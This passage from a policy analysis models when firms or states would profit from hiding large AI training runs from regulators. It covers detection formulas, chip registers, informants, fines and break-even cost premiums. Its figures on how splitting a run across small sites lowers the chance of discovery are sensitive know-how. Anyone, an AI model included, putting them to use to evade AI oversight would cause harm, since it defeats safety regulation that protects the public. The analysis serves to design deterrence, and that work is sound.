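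Uncertainty about q also lowers p. Suppose the authority is equally likely to have no means of finding small rooms or to have a q of 0.2%. The average q is still 0.1%, but the chance of discovery by searches is zero in the first case and about 80% in the second, which averages to 40% rather than 56%.

A further assumption is that finding one site exposes the whole run. Rahman argues that inspecting a single site can yield evidence of the others, but concedes that a regulator who finds one may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger operation. If only half of the sites found led inspectors to the rest of the run, p would fall from 56% to 34%, and if a quarter did, to 18%. Finding a site without exposing the others would hardly hurt the developer. On average the authority would find fewer than one of the 34 rooms, each holding about $740,000 of hardware, and newer training methods can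 continue after losing a site. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors visit all suspected sites at once.

Rahman recommends a memory limit for unregistered clusters. A room of sixteen Nvidia GH200 chips would exceed it, so an inspector who found such a room could act without having to prove that a larger training run existed.

Other risks belong to the project as a whole, however many sites it has. A bank may report a payment, or a senior manager may talk. Rahman thinks that private companies in market economies could not easily hide purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars from financial investigators. Writing r for the monthly chance that something of this kind exposes the project:

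p = 1 − (1 − q)^(n × t) × (1 − r)^t

With an r of 1% a month, the chance of discovering the 34-room run rises from 56% to 65%. Rahman expects evaders to choose long runs, because shorter ones need more sites, which cost more and are more visible. In this formula, the two-year, 34-room run is less likely to be found than the one-year, 101-room run only if r is below about 2.7% a month.

### Rahman's ratings and Baker's six layers

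Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private developers and against states, and by the burden they would place on everyone else. The ratings are judgements without probabilities.

| Countermeasure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Informant schemes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
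| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

No measure rates high against a state. Only two rate high against private developers at an acceptable burden: a chip register, which shows that chips are missing, and informants, who can say where they are.

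A register works best when the chips' locations can be verified. In the method Rahman describes, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip. If many chips stopped replying, that would alert the authorities.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews to propose six layers of verification. The first uses security features inside AI chips. The second and third use devices attached to the chips to intercept the data passing between them or measure physical signs such as power use. The other three depend on people: informant schemes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues argue that any one layer, if fully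 built, could verify an agreement by itself, and that several would reinforce each other.

If each of the six layers had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, and they were fully independent, together they would have an 88% chance. The three that depend on people would have a 66% chance. Baker and colleagues expect developers to be able to get around the other three until much more research is done, so states could set up only the human layers with little preparation. They say it is unclear how effective the human layers would be, since that depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. An engineer who won't contact an informant scheme will probably also lie in an interview, so those two layers together may be no more effective than one.

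Their proposal covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. It would easily cover the fourteen-site version of the reference run, which uses about 100,000 chips. Rahman's 10²⁵ run uses only 544 chips, so the proposal would not cover it, even though the run would break both EU law and the draft treaty.

The US government may soon require one of these measures. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes the Chip Security Act. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the act would make chipmakers track the location of advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect any have reached a prohibited user. Nvidia has announced that it will require some cloud companies outside the US to use its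 tracking technology.

The inspections in the act look weak. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out that the version passed by a House committee in March lists "periodic" site audits as only one of about four acceptable mechanisms. An owner who knows when inspectors will come can move the chips first, so a visit the developer can predict adds almost nothing to q, the chance of being caught.

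### Fines and prison

Of the laws now in force that require developers to declare training runs, the EU's has the largest fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

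For a firm with Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion, the maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $138 million, or 14% of the cost of the reference run. If Anthropic's revenue continued for a full year at its pace in the first half of 2026, it would total about $33 billion and the maximum fine would be about $980 million, nearly the whole cost of the run. For a developer with little revenue, the maximum is €15 million, less than 2% of the cost. The EU's fine is therefore a much greater threat to an established company than to a well-funded newcomer.

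Exclusion from the EU market could cost a developer more than the fine. If a developer earned, for example, a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a year's exclusion would cost it nearly seven times as much in sales as the largest possible fine. But the AI Act covers models put on the EU market, so a developer who kept a hidden model for its own use outside Europe might escape both penalties.

The American state laws carry much smaller penalties. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. New York's original RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI models, allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million. The amendment also changed which developers bear the heaviest duties, replacing a threshold based on computation with one based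 on annual revenue of more than $500 million, as in California. A new company could therefore train a very large model before those duties applied to it. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* adds that failing to file a required disclosure costs $1,000 a day, and that enforcement begins on 1 January 2027.

Illinois adopted the same maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million in SB 315, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The text published by the Illinois General Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The maximum fine for a first violation is a thousandth of that dollar threshold. The law also requires outside audits from 2028, which may deter more than the fines because an auditor with access to a company's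 computing records could notice an undeclared run.

A bill in the US Senate would set a higher federal penalty. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Over the reference run's 130 days, the maximum fine for one continuous violation would be about $32 million. If a court counted each of fourteen hidden sites as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $450 million.

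US export law has the harshest penalties, though it punishes illegal chip exports, not the failure to declare a run. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a deliberate violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The government can instead impose a civil fine of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

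| Law | Largest penalty | Share of the cost of a $1 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 14% on Anthropic's 2025 revenue; under 2% for a firm with little revenue |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.1% |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.1%, then 0.3% |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.1%, then 0.3% |
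| Schatz–Warner bill (proposed) | $250,000 per violation per day | 3% for one violation |
| US export law, civil | Twice the value of the transaction | 620% if smugglers supplied all the chips |
| US export law, criminal | $1 million and 20 years in prison | 0.1%, plus prison |

The civil fine under export law grows with the size of the run because it depends on the price of the chips. The reference run's 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion including their servers, so the maximum fine would be twice that, or $6.2 billion. Prison works differently because managers must serve their own sentences, whereas a company can pay their fines.

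### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have punished any developer for an undeclared training run. The fines in the table are legal maximums, and a developer might reasonably expect to pay less.

EU enforcement is at an early stage. According to Mills, the Commission requested information from more than 30 AI companies on 1 September. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

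Under draft EU rules, the Commission could impose a fine within five years, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A developer would therefore risk a fine long after training ended. If former staff and business partners together had a 0.5% chance each month of revealing a finished run, the cumulative chance would reach 26% after five years and 45% after ten.

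The Megaspeed export case shows how long punishment can take. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, in 2024. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025, and that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to companies on it, on 23 November 2026. The process took about as long as the longest training run Rahman allows for, so a developer investigated at the same pace could finish its model before any penalty arrived.

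Congress had not passed the chip bills by 1 December. Nothing adopted since October, including the November rule on remote use of restricted chips, raises the penalty for hiding a training run.

### Paying informants

Anyone who knows about a covert run could report it, so the chance of exposure grows with the number of people who know, as it does with the number of sites. If the reference run's experiments also had to stay secret, the project would need about 1,140 person-years of research staff. With an illustrative chance of one in a thousand that any person reports the project in a given year, the chance that at least one person does so would be 68%. If the firm hid only the final run and told a fifth of its staff, about 180 person-years of work would involve people who knew, and the chance would be 16%. These figures leave out technicians, suppliers and landlords, whose numbers grow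 with every extra site.

The usual model for paying informants is the scheme run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which gives them 10–30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. According to Rahman, the scheme has recovered billions of dollars.

An informant's reward depends on the size of the fine, and most AI laws set small fines. If California paid informants 10% to 30% of the money it collected, as the SEC does, an informant would get at most $300,000 for a $1 million violation. That is less than one year of the $330,000 median pay that Cottier and colleagues assumed for research staff. Someone who expected to lose a career in the industry might want ten years' pay, or $3.3 million, which would require a fine of $11 million at a 30% reward or $33 million at 10%. Among the laws that now require declarations, only the EU's allows fines that large.

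American legislators have applied the model to chip smuggling. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed and the House has not yet voted on. Informants whose original information led to a successful case would receive 10–30% of the fines collected. The Commerce Department's export office would have to open a secure reporting site within 120 days, begin investigating credible reports within 60 days, and update the informant every 30 days. The office of Mike Rounds, the bill's sponsor, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each. A civil fine of $200 million, twice the value of a $100 million deal, would bring an informant $20 million to $60 million.

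The act would not cover a developer who bought its chips legally and hid only the training run. Rahman recommends a parallel scheme for unauthorised training. That scheme would need either fines large enough to pay for it or a separate fund.

Protection from retaliation is also incomplete. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, was still pending in November 2026. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report breaches of federal AI law, security weaknesses that could lead to theft, or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger. No federal law requires developers to declare a training run, so the bill might not protect an employee who reported a run that broke only California's rules.

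### Reputation

Discovery can also cost a company customers, investors and staff. Economists estimate this loss with event studies, which measure how far a company's share price moves when bad news breaks:

1. They use past prices to work out how the company's shares normally move with the market.
2. They subtract the predicted movement from the actual one on the days around the news. The difference is the abnormal return.
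3. They multiply the abnormal return by the company's market value, which gives the loss in dollars.
4. They subtract the fines and legal costs that investors could expect, and treat what is left as lost reputation.

The best-known estimate of the penalties for false accounting comes from *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008), which covers 585 American companies that the SEC had pursued. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large. For every dollar by which false accounts had inflated its value, a company lost that dollar, another 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 through damage to its reputation.

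Such estimates are sensitive to the data. Karpoff, Koester and colleagues (2017), in *Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research*, compared four widely used databases with the histories of 1,243 enforcement cases and found that a study's results can depend on which database it uses. The final step can also introduce error, because anything the researchers fail to subtract is counted as reputational loss.

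The figure of 7.5 probably doesn't apply to hidden training runs. False accounts deceive investors, who respond by charging more for their money. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so they suffered little or no reputational loss. Pollution mostly harms people who don't do business with the polluter. An undeclared training run is more like pollution than false accounting, since it puts the public at risk but customers still get a working model.

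Volkswagen falls between the two, because it misled both regulators and the customers who had bought its diesel cars as clean. In September 2015, American regulators announced that the cars, which the company had sold in the US for about six years, contained software that reduced emissions only during official tests. Volkswagen's shares fell by about a third in two trading days, which removed roughly €25 billion of market value. By 2020, fines, repairs and compensation had cost more than €30 billion. That is enough to explain the whole fall, so this simple comparison doesn't show a separate reputational loss. American courts also sent two employees to prison, one for seven years.

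The fall in a company's market value after a scandal doesn't reliably measure the penalty for misconduct, because investors may also be reacting to the loss of its chief executive or the prospect of tighter export rules.

Today's AI companies are so large that even a small percentage fall in their value matters. A 1% fall for a company worth $500 billion (both figures are illustrative) is $5 billion, five times the cost of the reference run. The table shows each loss multiplied by two of the chances of discovery calculated above: 16% for a firm whose only risk of exposure is staff who know about the final run, and 63% for fourteen sites with a q of 1%.

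| Loss if discovered | Size | Expected penalty at 16% | Expected penalty at 63% |
|---|---|---|---|
| California fine, one violation | $1 million | $0.16 million | $0.63 million |
| EU fine on Anthropic's 2025 revenue | $138 million | $22 million | $87 million |
| EU fine at Anthropic's 2026 pace | $980 million | $157 million | $617 million |
| 1% fall in the value of a $500 billion company | $5 billion | $800 million | $3.2 billion |

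The reputational penalty is the largest in the table and the least certain. If the fall in value were 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected penalty would be $80 million at the lower chance of discovery and $315 million at the higher, less than the expected EU fine at the 2026 pace.

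## When evasion stops paying for a firm

A firm that hides a training run accepts the cost premium and the expected penalty either to gain a model that the rules forbid or only to save the expense of following them. The break-even premium is the highest cost premium at which hiding still pays, after counting the expected penalty.

### Deriving the break-even premium

Suppose a declared run costs Cd and gives the firm a model worth Vd over its life:

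Declared profit = Vd − Cd

A covert run costs more by the premium, m, so the firm spends (1 + m)·Cd on a model worth Vc. With probability p, the authority finds the run. The firm then loses a share f of the model's value and pays a penalty S, which includes fines and any other losses, such as damage to its reputation. On average:

Covert profit = (1 − p·f)·Vc − (1 + m)·Cd − p·S

Setting the two profits equal and solving for m gives the break-even premium:

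Break-even premium = [(1 − p·f)·Vc − Vd − p·S] ÷ Cd

If the result is 50%, hiding pays as long as the actual premium is below 50%. If the result is negative, hiding loses money even if the premium is zero.

Under a ban on large runs, a firm's best lawful alternative is usually a smaller model that costs less than Cd, and the money saved counts towards Vd. If the smaller model is worth $2.2 billion and costs $200 million, the firm saves $800 million of the $1 billion it would otherwise spend. Vd is then $2.2 billion plus $800 million, or $3 billion.

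The examples below use the $1 billion reference run. The values of the models and the chances of discovery are illustrative.

### A reporting law

Under a reporting law, the firm can train the model whether it declares the run or hides it. Suppose the model is worth $5 billion if declared and $5.05 billion if hidden, because hiding it saves the firm $50 million in evaluations, paperwork and unwelcome scrutiny. The authority has a 10% chance of finding the hidden run, but the firm keeps its model even if caught, so f is 0.

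| Fine | Calculation ($ billion) | Break-even premium |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5.05 − 5 − 0.0001 | 5% |
| $1.2 billion | 5.05 − 5 − 0.12 | −7% |

The smaller fine is California's maximum for one violation, and the larger is the EU's maximum for a firm with a turnover of $40 billion.

With the small fine, the break-even premium is about 5%, which is also the extra cost of hiding a final run at one large site with its own power, the cheapest of the three worked cases. But a firm under these laws doesn't need its own power station, because it could train in an ordinary data centre and misreport the size of the run. Its main extra cost would then be staff, at about 3%, and hiding would leave it roughly $20 million better off. A $200 million fine would cancel that gain at a 10% chance of discovery, while California's fine is too small to cancel it even if discovery were certain.

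*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same calculation to India's data-protection law. In its example, compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while a breach risks a fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. A 3% chance of punishment is then enough to make compliance pay, so deterrence depends on the regulator's ability to detect breaches, not the size of the fine. Similarly, if an AI reporting law carried a $1.2 billion fine, a chance of discovery of about 4% would cancel the $50 million gain. With a $1 million fine, better detection would achieve almost nothing.

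A firm gains more from hiding when the law requires more of developers. If evaluations also delayed the model's release by a month, at the $140 million estimated earlier, the break-even premium would rise from 5% to 19%. California may soon require more. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state published recommendations for safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. Oversight would make discovery more likely, but each added duty also gives firms more reason to hide, so the fine would have to rise with the duties.

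*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's current law as relying on developers to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. A firm that hides a training run keeps it out of that evidence, and the fine does little to deter this.

### A cap on training

Under a cap, the reference run is illegal. Suppose the hidden model is worth $5 billion and the best lawful alternative is worth $3 billion. If the authority finds the run, it takes the model away, so f is 1.

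| Chance of discovery | Break-even premium with a $1 million fine | Break-even premium with a $1.2 billion fine |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 76% |
| 40% | 0% | −48% |

At a 20% chance of discovery, the firm could double its spending and still break even under the small fine. The large fine is 1,200 times as big but lowers the break-even premium by only 24 percentage points. At a 40% chance, hiding doesn't pay under either fine, because even the cheapest covert run costs more than an open one. Firms have a much stronger reason to hide under a cap than under the reporting law, because the difference in value between hiding and obeying is $2 billion under the cap and $50 million under the law.

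The formula can also be solved for the chance of discovery above which hiding stops paying:

Highest tolerable chance of discovery = (Vc − Vd − m·Cd) ÷ (f·Vc + S)

The next table uses the premiums from the worked cases for a firm that has to hide its experiments too and pays 1.5 times the normal price for chips.

| Layout | Cost premium | Highest tolerable chance, $1 million fine | Highest tolerable chance, $1.2 billion fine |
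|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, one large site | 50% | 30% | 24% |
| Case B, four large sites joined by fibre | 59% | 28% | 23% |
| Fourteen sites, slow connections | 136% | 13% | 10% |
| Case C at 10²⁵ FLOP, small rooms | 218% | Never pays | Never pays |

The last row assumes that the smaller run's values bear the same proportion to its cost.

Cases A and B could pay off at a 20% chance of discovery, but their actual chance is probably higher, because their sites draw 131 and 33 megawatts and satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts. Fourteen smaller sites are harder to find, but they cost so much more that a one-in-eight chance of discovery is enough to deter the firm. Searches alone would create that risk if the authority had slightly more than a 0.1% chance of finding each site each month.

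Informants could deter a firm from using any of these layouts. The earlier estimate put the risk of exposure at 68% if each member of the research staff had a one-in-1,000 chance of reporting the project in a given year. Even a one-in-4,000 chance would make the risk about 24%, the highest at which evasion at a single large site could still pay under the larger fine.

Small runs are harder to deter. A run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $3.6 million if declared and would need only two rooms if hidden. With the same mark-up on chips and staff, hiding it adds about 73% to the cost. If its values are again five and three times its declared cost, the firm gains about $4.6 million by hiding it, and losing the model would deter the firm only if the chance of discovery were above 25%. Searches with a 0.1% monthly chance of finding each room would bring the chance of discovery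 to only 5%.

A large fixed fine works well here because it doesn't shrink when the training run is smaller. At a 5% chance of discovery, a fine of about $75 million would cancel the gain from evasion. At a 0.5% chance, the fine would have to be about $900 million, which is less than the EU's maximum for a firm with a $40 billion turnover.

*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) reaches a related result for a different offence, training a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. It assumes that the chance of detection depends on how much a firm copies, and finds that a limited penalty can prevent copying altogether if detection is reliable. The penalty has to grow as the chance of detecting the smallest violation falls. A training cap has the same weakness, since inspectors are least likely to find its smallest violations.

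These results depend on how much a firm loses by obeying the cap. If the firm could lawfully do nothing with its $1 billion except keep it, Vd would be $1 billion instead of $3 billion. The break-even premium at a 40% chance of discovery and a $1.2 billion fine would then be 152% instead of −48%, and hiding on fourteen sites would be profitable. A regulator can therefore also reduce evasion by making compliance more valuable, for example by letting firms that stay under the cap sell their models freely. Each extra $100 million of lawful value lowers the break-even premium by ten percentage points.

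### Which lever works best

A regulator can raise the cost premium, improve detection, increase the fine or take away more of the model's value. The table shows the effect of changing one of these at a time, starting from either the reporting law with its $1 million fine or the cap with a $1.2 billion fine and a 20% chance of discovery.

| Change | Break-even premium, reporting law | Break-even premium, cap |
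|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 76% |
| Chance of discovery doubles | 5% | −48% |
| Fine doubles | 5% | 52% |
| Fine rises by $1 billion | −5% | 56% |
| Firm keeps its model after discovery | 5% (as now) | 176% |
| Firm loses the whole value of its model after discovery | −46% | 76% (as now) |

Under a cap, raising the probability of detection is the most effective way to deter evasion, because a firm that is caught pays the fine and also loses the model. Each extra percentage point of detection probability lowers the break-even premium by 6.2 points. A regulator would have to raise the fine by $310 million to get the same effect.

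Loss of the model comes next. If the firm could keep the model, the cap's break-even premium would rise by 100 points, to 176%, and the firm could afford any layout in the table except the small rooms. But the authority has to find the run in time. If it finds the run when the model has already earned half its value, f is 0.5, and even a 40% chance of discovery with the $1.2 billion fine leaves a break-even premium of 52%, enough to cover a single large site.

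Raising the cost premium can push it above the break-even premium, which stays the same. A chip register that tripled the price of unrecorded chips would raise the premium for a single large site to 140%, above the 100% break-even premium for a firm facing the small fine and a 20% chance of discovery. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a way to combine this with a penalty. Governments would let companies buy large numbers of the most advanced chips only if they submitted to oversight. A firm caught hiding a run would then risk losing its future supply of chips, which for a large developer could be worth far more than any fine.

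Although raising fines is the last priority under a cap, it is the first under a reporting law like California's. Under a reporting law, a firm keeps its model, gains little from hiding, and faces a fine too small for better detection to matter. Restricting sales would also work, and Stan reports that the EU can already limit access to a model. If a firm earned a fifth of the model's value in Europe and lost that fifth after discovery, the reporting law's break-even premium would fall from 5% to −5%, just as it would if the fine rose by $1 billion.

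The levers also support one another, because large fines can fund rewards for informants. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how three informants revealed in 2016 that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of its customers' money a day. The bank paid $415 million, of which the informants received $83 million. An informant scheme under California's law could not offer such a reward. The law also protects informants less than its supporters had wanted. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened the safeguards.

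Detection is likely to become harder over time. Regulators will have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better chips and low-communication training let the same computation fit into smaller sites. Both trends make discovery less likely, and the second also reduces the extra cost of training in secret. A cap that deters evasion when it takes effect could stop doing so a few years later, even if the law doesn't change.

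### Small chances and large fines

The economist Gary Becker made the classic case for relying on fines in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, a reprint of a 1968 essay). He assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. Offenders who are indifferent to risk respond only to the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. Police and courts cost money, while a fine just transfers it from the offender to the state, so the cheapest policy is to let the chance of punishment fall close to zero and raise the fine to match.

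For the reporting law, the expected fine has to exceed $50 million if hiding costs nothing extra. A regulator could reach that threshold with a 10% chance of discovery and a $500 million fine, or save most of the cost of inspections with a 1% chance and a $5 billion fine. Under the cap, a lower chance of discovery also has to be offset by a larger total loss, but the authority can increase only the fine. The model accounts for $5 billion of the $6.2 billion at stake, and the authority can't take away more than the model is worth. If the chance of discovery fell from 40% to 20%, the fine would have to rise from $1.2 billion to $7.4 billion to keep the expected loss the same.

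Becker also notes that people with judicial experience commonly think the chance of punishment deters more than its severity. He quotes Lord Shawness, who wrote in 1965 that "Certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment." In Becker's model, this holds only for offenders who like risk. Those who dislike risk respond more to a heavier punishment. The studies of serious crime that he cites mostly found that the chance of conviction had the larger effect, but AI companies may respond differently. Shareholders who own many companies should be roughly indifferent to a risk in one of them. A founder who has staked everything on reaching the frontier first may be closer to liking risk, in which case better detection would deter them more than a larger fine.

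The main objection to Becker's cheapest policy is that a firm can't pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. People in this position take too much risk because others bear the rest of the loss. In the break-even formula, S can therefore be no larger than the assets the firm has left to lose.

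Under the reporting law, a $1.2 billion fine would take only $300 million from a new company that raises enough money for the run and has $300 million of other assets. The expected fine falls from $120 million to $30 million, and the break-even premium rises from −7% to 2%, so hiding becomes profitable again if the firm can keep the extra cost below 2%. Under the cap, the break-even premium rises from 76% to 94%. The authority can still take the model, which deters a poor firm much better than a fine does.

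In Shavell's analysis, the problem is smaller under a rule that punishes people only for failing to take proper care, because careful people avoid liability entirely. A duty to declare works the same way. The fine only has to make declaring cheaper than evading, and doesn't have to match the harm a dangerous model could do, which no company could pay for. The new company above would declare if the chance of discovery rose to 17%.

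*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines two remedies for firms with too few assets. Requiring a minimum level of assets before a firm may carry out a risky activity can shut out small firms whose activity would have been worthwhile. Compulsory insurance encourages firms to take care if insurers can see how careful they are, but otherwise weakens that incentive. A covert run is hidden from the insurer as well as the regulator, so insurance seems poorly suited to deterring it. An asset requirement for buyers of very large numbers of chips looks more promising, provided it also covers parent companies. Otherwise, a rich firm could put the run in a subsidiary with almost no assets.

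Some economic models of AI regulation leave out the chance that violations go undetected. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that audits and fines lead developers to invest more in safety but somewhat reduce the profits from adopting AI. It assumes perfect enforcement, under which the reporting law would need a fine of just over $50 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, the fine would need to be ten times as large.

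### What the formula leaves out

#### Selling a hidden model

The examples under the cap assume that a hidden model is worth as much to its owner as one trained openly, which probably overstates its value. A firm can't advertise a model that it was forbidden to train, and any customer might ask where the model came from. Serving many customers would also take a lot of chips, which the firm would have to explain or hide.

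A fairly small loss of value can make evasion unprofitable. With a 20% chance of discovery and a $1 million fine, hiding stops paying under the cap if secrecy cuts the model's value by a quarter, even with no cost premium. A firm that pays the 50% premium of a single large site needs to get at least seven-eighths of the model's full value for hiding to pay. It might come close by using the model only inside the company, to write software or speed up research, but most revenue today comes from selling access.

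The firm could instead sell the model openly and lie about how it was trained. The model would be unusually good for its declared computation, but that would be weak evidence of a lie. At the present rate of progress, the computation needed to reach a given performance falls by two-thirds each year, so a model that seems to have used three times its declared computation might come from an honest firm whose methods are a year ahead of its rivals'.

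A regulator that doubts a firm's compliance could ask for documents. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can require developers of general-purpose models to provide any information needed to show that they have complied, and can fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself. When asked about a hidden training run, a firm must either admit it or commit a second offence by lying, which requires more of its employees to take part.

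Under a reporting law, a hidden model loses little value, because the firm can sell it as long as the authority believes the firm's declaration. The need for secrecy therefore reduces evasion of a cap much more than evasion of a reporting duty.

#### Auditors, investors and banks

The formula treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but a run that costs more than $1 billion involves many people. Auditors check what the firm bought, investors ask what their money has produced, and a company that plans to sell shares has to publish much of this in a prospectus. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could also report large or unusual purchases of AI hardware. They cite a case from the early 2010s in which one bank's report of a suspicious transaction exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million.

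A private company funded by a few loyal investors has fewer outsiders to satisfy than a listed one. A listed company may have to falsify its accounts to hide the spending, which would be a more serious offence than failing to declare a training run. Deceiving investors this way would also expose the firm to heavy reputational losses, which an undeclared run alone would probably not cause.

#### The managers' own risk

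Managers decide whether to hide a run but receive only a small part of the gain. For a single large site under the cap, with a 20% chance of discovery and a $1.2 billion fine, the firm's break-even premium is 76% and its actual premium is 50%, so hiding is worth an expected $260 million. A manager who owns 1% of the company gains an expected $2.6 million. A manager who valued avoiding prison at more than $13 million would refuse if discovery always led to a prison sentence.

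Becker values a prison sentence by the earnings and freedom that the prisoner loses, so a sentence of a given length is a larger penalty for highly paid people. Prison is therefore a strong threat to the leaders of AI companies, even when the firm has no assets to pay a fine. But the AI laws now in force rely on fines, and prison is a risk mainly for related offences such as smuggling chips or defrauding investors. Managers may also hope to sell their shares and leave before anyone finds out, in which case the formula would overstate deterrence.

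#### Races between firms

The value of obeying a cap depends on whether rivals obey it too. If a firm suspects that a competitor is training in secret, it would expect stronger competition for its own lawful model, and its estimate of Vd might fall from $3 billion to $2 billion. At a 40% chance of discovery and a $1.2 billion fine, the break-even premium would then rise from −48% to 52%. The hidden model would also be worth less if a rival had one, but even if its value fell to $4.5 billion, the break-even premium would be 22%. The firm might therefore consider hiding its own training even if the rival had obeyed the cap.

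A firm might even accept a loss on the run itself if it feared that falling behind would put it out of business. Open competition already creates a milder version of this pressure. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports a warning from Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for digital policy, that some companies might release products without enough testing because competition was so hard. Inspections that firms can trust would lower the chance of a race, because a firm that knows its rivals are obeying has less to lose by obeying too. An authority that finds no violations should therefore publish enough about its inspections for competitors to believe the result.

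## When evasion stops paying for a state

A firm that hides a training run risks fines, the loss of its model and prison for its managers. No court can impose these penalties on a state that hides a run from a treaty partner. The partner can impose sanctions, sabotage the project, attack it or leave the agreement, but each of these has some downside for the partner too. The break-even formula still applies to a state, but most of its terms take different values.

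### What hiding costs a state

Secrecy is cheaper for a state than for a firm. A government that controls its utilities can supply a hidden site from the public grid at the normal price. It can classify the project, making it a crime for staff to talk, and assign people to the work instead of outbidding other employers. Its staff factor, c, is therefore about 1.25, compared with 1.6 for a firm that also has to hide its experiments. Governments also usually borrow more cheaply than any firm in their economy, so they avoid the extra interest lenders might charge a company that has nothing to show them.

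The price of chips depends on when the state starts. If it sets chips aside before a treaty takes effect, it gives up only what those chips would have earned elsewhere, and the price factor, *a*, is about 1. If it starts later and has to buy unrecorded chips, it pays a mark-up, as other buyers do. The table compares the cost premiums for the $1 billion reference run, with a mark-up of 1.5 times for buyers. The underground row uses twice the cost of ordinary buildings.

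| Layout | Firm that buys unrecorded chips | State that buys unrecorded chips | State that diverts its own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large site | 50% | 38% | 8% |
| One large site, underground | 62% | 50% | 20% |
| Fourteen sites, slow connections | 136% | 116% | 64% |

The figures in the last column are too low for a country that is short of chips. In China, dealers ask several times the American price for Nvidia's best servers, so diverting a chip to secret training takes it from a Chinese company that badly wants it.

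### What the hidden model is worth

A firm has to sell its model to profit from it, and selling a hidden model is difficult. A government can use one inside its armed forces and intelligence agencies for years without outside customers, so secrecy reduces the model's value only slightly.

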